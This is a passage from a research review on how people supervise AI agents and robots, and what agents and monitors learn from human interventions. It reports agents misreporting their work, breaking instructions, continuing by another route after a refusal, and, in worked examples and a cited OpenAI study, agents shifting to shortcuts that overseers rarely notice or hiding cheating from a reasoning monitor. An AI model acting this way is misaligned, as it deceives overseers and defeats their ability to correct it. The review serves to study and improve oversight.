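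The progress rule in *Q-OIL* can miss this difference because it measures true progress from values that no overseer can see. The bad grip immediately lowers the robot's chance of success, so the rule could predict an intervention at 0 seconds, but the overseer sees a robot that has picked up a mug. Such cases may explain some of the rule's wrong flags. To predict what gets recorded, a model of the overseer would need to measure the progress the overseer can see.

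Nobody has fitted the rule to people supervising software agents, but the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues is consistent with it. Participants readily identified the defects that held up the task but missed most of the silent ones.

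## What do records of people supervising AI agents show?

People who supervise coding agents approve nearly every action the agent asks to take, and in a large experiment they approved most of the dangerous ones too. They object much more often to the agent's plans and finished work. Intervention data from permission prompts will therefore look very different from data from conversations, even for the same agent.

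### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking most users to approve each action. Instead, a monitor called auto mode would check the actions and block the dangerous ones. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an experiment that compared the monitor with people.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran.

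The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also says that the monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the monitor allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
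| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A log of these sessions would contain 910 dangerous commands marked "accept" and 143 marked "reject". A developer who treated acceptance as approval would have more than six dangerous commands labeled as fine for each one labeled as an error. The 110 commands that both let through would normally go undetected, though overlaps like this one can help estimate how many there are.

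These figures compare only hit rates, and a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. Together with the 89% hit rate, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.9. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts, theirs was about 0.8. The monitor's d′ is rough because it combines two tests and probably two versions of the monitor, but the gap is too large to arise only because the monitor blocks more readily.

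The experiment may make people look worse at supervising than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone who believes that nothing in a test environment can be damaged has little reason to refuse a dangerous command. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals wear people down but points out that the monitor still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic also concedes in its earlier article that the monitor may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

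People let serious errors through in real work as well. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the systems may flag different kinds of sessions in each.

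### Why did testers block less later on?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but the announcement doesn't give the rejection rate on harmless prompts. Without that rate, we can't tell whether testers got worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or became less willing to block commands in general.

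Suppose that testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, a figure borrowed from ordinary use for illustration. Their sensitivity was then

d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93

If they still rejected 3% of harmless prompts after 50 prompts, d′ had fallen to z(0.05) − z(0.03), or 0.24, and they could barely tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. If d′ was still 0.93, then z(F) must have been −1.64 − 0.93 = −2.57, so they were rejecting only 0.5% of harmless prompts. In that case only their criterion had moved. Or they may have stopped reading some of the prompts, which would have lowered both rejection rates by the same proportion:

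| What changed | Harmless prompts rejected early | Harmless prompts rejected later | The tester later in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3% | 3% | d′ is 0.24 instead of 0.93 |
| Criterion | 3% | 0.5% | c is 2.11 instead of 1.42 |
| Attention | 3% | 0.9% | Approves about 70% of prompts unread |

The three explanations predict about 300, 50 and 90 rejections in 10,000 late prompts. The study had over a thousand sessions, so it probably produced enough harmless prompts to tell the explanations apart. If the vendor kept the answers, the question may be easy to settle.

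Testers approved 83% of clearly dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. People who are paying attention rarely miss obvious targets that often, so from the start many testers may have been approving commands without reading them, or may have thought the commands could do no harm in a test.

The fall may also have causes other than testers becoming less careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they are more likely to see the dangerous command late. Suppose half of the testers are careful and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and block 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the later figure is 5%, although nobody has become less careful. Long sessions may also involve harder tasks,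 or an agent that needs many commands because it is struggling. A fairer test would have everyone work through more than 50 prompts, with the dangerous one appearing at a random point.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it thinks many users click through by reflex. The experiment supports this, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 98% of them. An earlier Anthropic article put the rate at 93%. Rejections may have fallen from 7% to 3% because the agent improved, users became less careful, or the two figures cover different users.

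Agents take many actions without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or chosen not to be prompted again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Some of these rules approve any Python program, which is close to approving everything.

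Users were much more likely to reject plans, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in transcripts of real coding sessions. Handing over a plan made up about 0.15% of agents' tool use, but it was the last step before 14.7% of users' interruptions.

People aren't necessarily 13 times as careful with plans, because a plan is partly a proposal and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Plans may also contain more mistakes than single commands, and correcting a mistake before the work begins saves more time. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

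*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, they had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. The paper's example of such a prompt is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. Because the 105 cases were discovered through the damage, they include errors that an intervention log would record as accepted.

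Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents. The developers reported their own habits, though, and those who know the risks may be more honest about approving actions without close review.

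For training, the reasons people approve requests matter as much as how often they approve them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also reports that one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the user approves the second route or never sees it, the log contains a rejected action followed by an accepted one with the same effect.

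### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that experienced Claude Code users automatically approve all actions more often than new users, but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

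Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the intervention data from experienced users will contain fewer decisions about single actions and more interruptions, which tend to come some time after the mistake.

These numbers could have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate. If an agent has the same chance of being interrupted at each step, and 5% of turns end in an interruption, then making turns 1.84 times as long raises that figure to 9%, even if people watch no more closely.

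The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The curves compare people at different levels of use, and those who disliked supervising this way may have left before reaching the higher levels.

The rise in interruptions is good evidence that many experienced users still pay some attention, but much weaker evidence that they catch as large a share of errors as they would by approving each step, because the study has no count of the errors. An interruption also can't stop a command that has already finished. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions that still needed approval and didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

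Interruptions are an imperfect label for errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The second resembles the stalled progress that prompted people to take over robots. But at least 19% of interruptions did not mark a mistake, because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

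Human involvement also varies with task complexity. Among agents that outside developers built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, figures Anthropic considers upper limits. Intervention data may therefore be scarcest for the work that is hardest to get right.

### What developers push back over

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the best public record of developers working with agents. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose owners had chosen to log their work. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. Much more often, they let the agent finish and then objected in their next message by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting that something was broken. This pushback followed about 46% of prompts. Users interrupted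 or pushed back about half the time.

The 46% pushback rate and the much lower 3% rejection rate for permission prompts measure different things. A turn can contain dozens of actions, and it ends with a result that the user can try out. Pushback also includes changes of mind. An AI model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases, so the 46% could be quite inaccurate.

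Pushback was most common where mistakes are easy to see. It followed 74% of prompts about the visible parts of an application, such as its layout. Visibility may not be the only reason, since agents may be worse at this work and it involves more questions of taste. The rate was also 74% for debugging version-control data, although most of those prompts came from the company that makes the logging tool.

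Security weaknesses seem to have drawn less attention. Baumann and colleagues used a program that looks for risky patterns to scan the code developers kept. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents had shared the writing. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both cases. This isn't a clean comparison, because the projects may have differed and a single type of warning made up a third of the findings. But it suggests that frequent objections don't guarantee that people are catching the errors that matter most.

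Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what developers object to. They analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and used an AI model to find and classify 16,118 episodes in which a developer's messages revealed a problem. An episode could have more than one label:

| What the developer objected to | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
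|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreporting its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Writing faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misunderstanding the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Going beyond the task | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Running malformed commands | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Developers may object most often to broken instructions partly because these are easy to notice. The developer wrote the instruction and knows what breaking it looks like, whereas a fault in the code can take many forms. Faulty code made up nearly three times as large a share of objections in editors as on the command line, perhaps because editors usually show the user the code. Differences in agents, users and tasks could also explain this gap.

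The survey answers fit this pattern. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 65% of the developers surveyed said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, but agents may simply attempt such commands less often.

About 90% of the episodes found by Tang and colleagues took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. This is reassuring about the errors that developers noticed, but it is little evidence about the errors they missed. The rate of episodes fell over time, while a growing share involved agents breaking instructions or making false reports. The transcripts are compatible with two explanations for this shift: agents improved faster at other things, such as writing correct code, or developers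 read less of the code and so found fewer of its faults.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Even errors that people notice can be missing from these records. Tang and colleagues count a problem only if the developer's messages reveal it, so they leave out cases where someone fixed the code by hand or ignored the output without saying so. In SWE-chat, developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote before saving their work, and they may have made many of those deletions without complaining. Sessions where the developer discarded everything may not appear at all, because the logging tool publishes a session only when some of the work is saved.

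An error that the developer never noticed doesn't even lead to a deletion, so finding it requires someone to judge the work independently of how the developer reacted.

Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. AI models judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of the conversations had only one question and answer, so the user sent no later message that could have included an objection. In conversations with more than one question, the figure was 50%. The chatbots were much weaker than current agents, and a user who gives no sign may still have noticed. The study therefore doesn't measure what share of agents' errors goes unseen today, but it shows how much a count of complaints can leave out.

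Auditors can do the same for coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research group Transluce, used an AI model to compare what agents told their users with what the transcripts showed. It found severe overselling, such as claiming that tests had passed when nobody had run them, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined. This works when the transcript contains evidence against the agent's claim. A defect that passes every check leaves no such evidence, so an auditor would have to find it in the code.

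Other researchers already score agents by users' reactions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, a set of 31,930 items built from the same sessions, counts an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer objects in the next message. The lab warns that this is not a controlled comparison, since each prompt went to only one system. Even in a controlled test, though, this scoring would favor agents whose errors are harder to notice. If two agents each made an error in 20% of their answers, and users noticed 75% of the first agent's errors and 8% of the second's (the rates at which programmers resolved the refund and timetable defects), the first agent would have 85% of its answers accepted and the second 98%.

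## What does an agent learn when only noticed errors are corrected?

An agent trained on interventions learns to avoid whatever overseers object to. If overseers catch every kind of error at least occasionally, enough training can in principle eliminate all of these errors. But if they never catch a certain kind, the interventions don't train the agent to stop making it, and penalties for other errors can make it more common. The size of the problem depends on how the training method treats interventions and their absence.

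### Copying the corrections

The simplest way to train a robot is behavioural cloning, which means recording an expert doing the task and training a policy to copy the recording. It often fails because small mistakes take the robot into situations the expert never encountered. The robot has nothing to copy there, so it makes larger mistakes.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, fill this gap with interventions. Their method has four steps:

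1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act until the expert thinks it is in danger and takes over.
3. Record the expert's actions until the robot is safe and the expert hands back control.
4. Add these actions to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The researchers used it to teach a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added up to 2,000 corrective ones in each of five rounds. In simulation, the car crashed and left the road less often than cars trained by cloning alone or by DAgger, an older method that switches control between human and robot at random.

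HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did on its own, so an error that the overseer misses never enters the new data as good behaviour. But the overseer also doesn't show the agent what to do instead, so the agent will probably keep making the error.

The method assumes that overseers react promptly and that their corrections are worth copying. Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where a person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. If interventions come late, the agent learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard instead of avoiding the situation.

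An agent that learns only from corrections can keep making the same mistake however much data it gets. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A robot can turn left or right at a junction. Turning right causes no trouble, but turning left takes it to a bad position, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates another left turn. A robot that turns left both times agrees with every correction it has received, so further training with HG-DAgger doesn't change its behavior, and the expert has to intervene on every run.

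The researchers also compared HG-DAgger with their own method on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps of expert control before the car stopped crashing (223 against 311), but the car's steering ended up about 60% jerkier. HG-DAgger's data came mostly from the expert's sudden swerves away from walls.

### Treating silence as good

Spencer and colleagues' method, expert intervention learning, uses the robot's own behaviour as well. It labels the last few steps before an intervention as bad and the rest of the robot's steps as good enough. It then learns a cost for each action a in each situation s that satisfies three conditions as far as possible:

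cost(s, a) ≤ B if the step was good enough

cost(s, a) > B if the step was bad

cost(s, overseer's action) < cost(s, any other action)

B is the threshold between good and bad, and the robot always chooses the action with the lowest cost. In the small-car tests, the researchers labeled the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead, a period they say is usually much longer than an expert's reaction time.

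The method assumes that overseers intervene exactly when the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. If they do, the periods without intervention provide many correct labels at no extra effort. But the method labels any error that overseers miss as good behaviour, so it is more vulnerable than HG-DAgger when they miss some kinds of error more than others.

When overseers only sometimes intervene on the same action, the conditions conflict. The paper's original goal is to break as few conditions as possible, so the action gets the more common label. An error that overseers miss more than half the time is therefore classed as good. This is only approximate in practice, because training uses a smoother version of the goal and the learned cost also depends on similar situations.

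Spencer and colleagues tested simulated overseers with different standards. Very strict overseers had to work more, partly because the car never got into varied situations it could learn from. Very lenient ones intervened so little that the car failed to learn. In a racing game, they used an overseer that often scored similar-looking situations very differently, so some bad situations counted as good. Both expert intervention learning and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. The researchers think an inexperienced human might have a similar effect.

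### Treating an intervention as a penalty

RLIF, the method by Luo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Training therefore favours behaviour that leads to fewer interventions.

The overseer doesn't need to be good at the task, because recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it. In one simulated walking test, the overseer's own walking scored about 20% of a reference expert's score, but the robot it trained scored 103%. With the same overseer, HG-DAgger reached only 12%. However, the simulated overseer used a separate measure of the robot's performance to decide when to intervene, so its judgement could be much better than its own walking.

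RLIF requires the timing of interventions to reflect how bad the agent's actions are. When the researchers made interventions random, the average score fell from 78 to 35 in a task where a robot hand turns a pen, and from 104 to 67 in the walking task.

In principle, late interventions are less of a problem for reinforcement learning than for copying, because reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier actions. In the earlier mug example, the robot's bad grip came about 100 actions before the overseer took over. If each step of delay reduces the penalty by 1%, the grip still receives about 37% of it, and the robot can learn that bad grips lead to interventions more often than good ones do. But if each step reduces the penalty by 5%, the grip receives less than 1% of it.

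Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the overseer's judgment, shortfall of the overseer's own actions) + δε/(1 − γ)

The overseer's judgment here means the policy they compare the robot against. δ is the smallest gap in value that they care about, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from the overseer's. γ is the discount factor, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 5, and the highest possible total reward is 100. Flaws that are each too small to draw an intervention can therefore add up.

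The proof assumes that overseers are more likely than not to intervene whenever the gap exceeds δ. It therefore gives no guarantee about a serious error that they catch only one time in 20.

Results with real people conflict. Luo and colleagues' robot learned to insert a peg every time after 20 minutes of training with a human operator. But when four people supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL*, RLIF failed to learn within the allowed steps. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too much on copying poor corrections. RLIF may have failed because people respond more to stalled progress than to single bad actions, but the tasks and operators also differed.

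The method in *Q-OIL* rewards the robot for completing the task and adds a small bonus for the actions people took when they intervened. It succeeded more often than both other methods. But a reward for completion helps only with errors that prevent completion, so it wouldn't discourage a robot from putting a mug with a hairline crack on the rack.

### Learning from late interventions

Zhu and colleagues measured how much delay harms an agent that copies corrections. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid robot on three data sets of equal size that differed in how late the interventions came. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones, a drop of 20% overall. The overseer was a program with access to the exact size of each error, because the robot was too hard for people to control. Real overseers would add other problems, but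 the experiment shows that delay does harm even when the corrections are good.

Their own method builds on the model described earlier, in which an overseer steps in when the sum of recent errors exceeds a threshold. After each intervention, the overseer rates how late it was. A 1 means a minor mistake, a 2 usually means a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, a 3 means that only immediate action can prevent the run from ending, and a 4 means that it is already too late. The method uses these ratings as estimates of the threshold.

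The method then compares pairs of stretches of behaviour. Suppose one stretch ended in an intervention when the overseer's threshold was 3, and another passed in silence when it was 2. The errors in the first must have added up to more than 3, and those in the second to no more than 2, so the first was worse. If the thresholds were the other way round, neither stretch would have to be worse. The method learns a cost for each action by fitting this formula to many such pairs:

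P(stretch i was worse than stretch j) = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total costs of the two stretches. If they are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Finally, the method trains the agent to copy the overseer's actions and to keep its costs low, even where the overseer did not intervene. The method can therefore assign a high cost to an early mistake without doing the same for every action between the mistake and the intervention.

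The researchers tested it with human overseers in a simple driving simulator. On a four-lane highway, a run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Training method | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Expert intervention learning | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 928 | 34% |
| The same method with rough ratings | 706 | 58% |

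Expert intervention learning did badly because it treated too much dangerous driving as good. The cars it trained were also the fastest. Zhu and colleagues chose its settings after trying several, so its designers might have got better results. The new method helped less at a roundabout and an intersection. Compared with HG-DAgger, it reduced early endings from 36% to 24% at the roundabout and from 45% to 40% at the intersection, where the two methods completed the turn about equally often.

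To test how much the method depends on overseers' ratings of their own delays, the researchers replaced those ratings with the thresholds they had asked overseers to aim for (last row of the table). Some of the improvement also came from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which any early ending automatically counted as a 4. Without those runs, 50% of highway trips ended early instead of 34%, so automatic crash detection supplied information that the interventions lacked.

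Overseers can rate only the interventions they make, and they judge how quickly they reacted from when they think the trouble began. Someone who didn't notice the bad grip on the mug might say they reacted quickly because they intervened soon after the handle caught on the rack. If nobody ever notices an error, the method learns to treat it as minor because nobody intervened.

### Many ways to avoid interventions

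Even a prompt intervention shows only that the agent should stop what it is doing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* works out what follows from this. Let d(s, a) be the share of the time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that this action draws an intervention. The policy's overall intervention rate is then

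I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

where the sum covers all situations and actions.

The possible values of d form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, it is always lowest on a face of this solid, which may be a flat side, an edge or a corner. All the policies on that face draw equally few interventions, so the interventions give no reason to choose one over another.

If overseers intervene on every action except the best one, the best policy is the only one left that avoids intervention. If they intervene on only one bad action in one situation, nearly every policy that avoids that action there is left, including many useless ones. The paper measures how informative the interventions are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies left.

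It illustrates the problem using a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. The overseer stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. In another simulation, where a two-legged robot has to run, an RLIF agent bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

The paper proposes a method called RIFT, which starts from an existing policy, π₀, such as one copied from demonstrations. It trains a new policy, π, to maximise the expected total of

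−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

KL measures how much the two policies' choices differ in the current situation, and ω sets how much this difference matters. When ω is small, RIFT optimizes for a policy that avoids interventions while staying as close as possible to the original. This was enough for the agent to learn to land in the landing task.

RIFT can fill gaps in the interventions only if the original policy contains the missing information. When the researchers used an original policy that had learned only from interventions and landed nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate. In another test, the overseer intervened only on the craft's horizontal movement, and some RIFT agents crashed into the ground because crashing never led to an intervention.

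No other way of choosing among the remaining policies would always work either. The paper proves that if more than one pattern of behaviour is left, whichever one is chosen, another would serve some possible goal better. An original policy copied from people may also contain the errors that overseers fail to notice, and RIFT would then tend to preserve them.

### Rare corrections and missing ones

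An error that overseers seldom correct has a different effect from one they never correct. Suppose φ*(s, a) is the probability that an action would draw an intervention from an overseer who misses nothing, and m(s, a) is the share of those interventions that a real overseer makes. The actual probability is

φ(s, a) = m(s, a) × φ*(s, a)

Suppose also that some policy never prompts an intervention. The lowest possible value of I(d) is then zero. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is zero only if the agent never takes an action for which φ is positive, however large or small φ is.

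If m is positive for every error, φ is positive for exactly the same actions as φ*. The same policies are therefore ideal, even if m is 0.6 for some errors and 0.05 for others. If m is zero for some kind of error, any policy whose only fault is that error also becomes ideal.

Rare corrections still slow down learning. If overseers catch an error 5% of the time, the agent makes it 20 times on average for each correction. The chance that 20 such errors in a row go uncorrected is 36% (0.95²⁰), so a small data set may contain no corrections of that error. The agent then has no more information about the error than if overseers could never see it.

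The researchers tested both delayed and missed interventions in the landing task. The table shows how often the trained agents landed successfully:

| Simulated overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| No misses | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the time | 31% | 99% |
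| Misses 95% of the time | 53% | 97% |
| Misses 99% of the time | 20% | 95% |

The RLIF figures have margins of error of around 20 percentage points in most rows, so the ups and downs between neighbouring rows mean little. But a delay of 32 steps clearly ruined RLIF's performance. RIFT's performance hardly dropped in either test, which for misses is what we would expect from the argument about rare corrections.

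These results are less reassuring about human overseers because the simulated overseer differed from people in two ways. First, it had a new chance to notice the problem at every step. Even with a 99% miss rate per step, it would have a 63% chance of stopping an error that lasted 100 steps. A person who doesn't understand what is wrong with a line of code may never notice the error, however long the line stays on the screen. Second, the simulated overseer was equally likely to miss every kind of error, whereas people miss some kinds far more often than others.

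False alarms weaken the argument too. If even perfect behaviour draws some interventions, the lowest possible rate is above zero and the size of φ starts to matter. Suppose overseers intervene 8% of the time when a coding agent runs a slow but necessary test, because the agent seems stuck, and 5% of the time when it skips the test. An agent that minimises interventions will learn to skip the test.

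### Two equally harmful shortcuts

Take an invented coding agent that can do a task honestly or use one of two shortcuts. It can delete a failing test, which overseers catch 60% of the time, or write code that gives the right answer only for the inputs in the test, which they catch 5% of the time. Both shortcuts do the same harm. If the agent has used each of them 100 times, the data contain:

| | Deleting the test | Faking the answer |
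|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 60 | 5 |
| Silences | 40 | 95 |
| Average penalty if each intervention costs 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

HG-DAgger would have 12 times as many corrections to copy for deleting the test as for faking the answer. Expert intervention learning, in its original form, would label deleting the test as bad and faking the answer as good.

To see what a penalty does, suppose the agent works honestly 80% of the time and uses each shortcut 10% of the time. If each task is a single choice, the policy that best meets RIFT's goal is

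new share ∝ old share × exp(−φ/ω)

With ω = 0.2 and no false alarms on honest work, the rate of deleting the test falls from 10% of tasks to 0.6%, but the rate of faking the answer falls only to 8.8%. Interventions drop by 88%, from 6.5% of tasks to 0.8%, while harmful shortcuts drop by only 53%. A developer who judged the agent by how often overseers intervened would overestimate the improvement.

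A smaller ω makes avoiding interventions more important. This would eventually remove both shortcuts, but only if honest work draws fewer interventions than faking. If overseers wrongly intervene on 10% of honest work, faking rises to 14% of tasks with ω = 0.2 and to 95% with ω = 0.01, so training harder against interventions makes the agent worse.

The agent may also have something to gain from a shortcut. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests, which honest work does 70% of the time and both shortcuts always do. There are no false alarms, and each intervention costs the agent a penalty P:

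| Penalty P | Honest work | Deleting the test | Faking the answer | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either shortcut |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 | Faking the answer |
| 5 | 0.70 | −2.00 | 0.75 | Faking the answer |
| 7 | 0.70 | −3.20 | 0.65 | Honest work |

Any penalty between 0 and 6 would make faking the answer the best choice. An agent that had used both shortcuts would switch to the one that overseers rarely notice, and the total harm might not fall. A penalty above 6 would make honest work the best choice. But if overseers also intervened on 5% of honest work, no penalty would be large enough, because honest work and faking would lose the same amount.

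In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a real training run at OpenAI. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in the reasoning it wrote before answering. With too much of this training, the model learned to keep such signs out of its reasoning but still cheated often. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

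That run shows that a penalty can reduce the visible signs of a behaviour much more than the behaviour itself. It doesn't show how agents respond to overseers who notice some errors and miss others. The penalty was not a human intervention, and the model became less open about its shortcuts, whereas the invented agent switches from one shortcut to another.

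## What goes wrong when a monitor is trained or tested on human interventions?

A monitor trained on human interventions learns to flag what people would have stopped rather than what is actually wrong, so it will tend to let through the errors that overseers miss. Testing it against interventions hides this weakness and can even make the better of two monitors look worse.

### Predicting the overseer or predicting the error

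Suppose a developer has a log that shows, for each of an agent's actions, whether the overseer intervened. The developer trains a monitor to predict this from x, a description of the action and its context. If overseers never raise false alarms, an intervention requires both an error and somebody who acts on it, so

P(intervention | x) = P(error | x) × e(x)

Here e(x) is the detection propensity of errors like x. With enough data, the monitor's score approaches the left-hand side, but the developer usually wants P(error | x).

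The two can rank actions in opposite orders. Imagine an agent that often edits code for refunds and timetables. The error rates below are invented, and the detection propensities are the rates at which people resolved the refund and timetable defects in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues:

| Type of edit | Chance of an error | Detection propensity | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
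| Refunds | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Timetables | 80% | 8% | 6.4% |

If the monitor blocks every edit that scores above 10%, it will stop all the refund edits, most of which are fine, and allow all the timetable edits, most of which are wrong.

Real overseers also raise false alarms, which adds a term to the formula:

P(intervention | x) = P(error | x) × e(x) + P(acceptable | x) × f(x)

where f(x) is the probability that an overseer stops an acceptable action like x. If people stop an agent from deleting its own temporary files 16% of the time, the monitor will give that harmless action a higher score than the faulty timetable edits. It learns what looks alarming as well as what people overlook.

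### Learning from the errors that people labeled

Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this problem called positive-unlabeled learning, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest have no label. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that an unlabeled example may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody labeled. Medical records, for instance, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so its absence from a record is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

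Intervention data has the same form once someone removes the false alarms. The actions that overseers intervened on are labeled errors, and the rest are a mixture of acceptable actions and errors the overseers missed.

Most methods for such data assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. In the formula, e(x) is then the same number, c, for every kind of error, and

P(intervention | x) = c × P(error | x)

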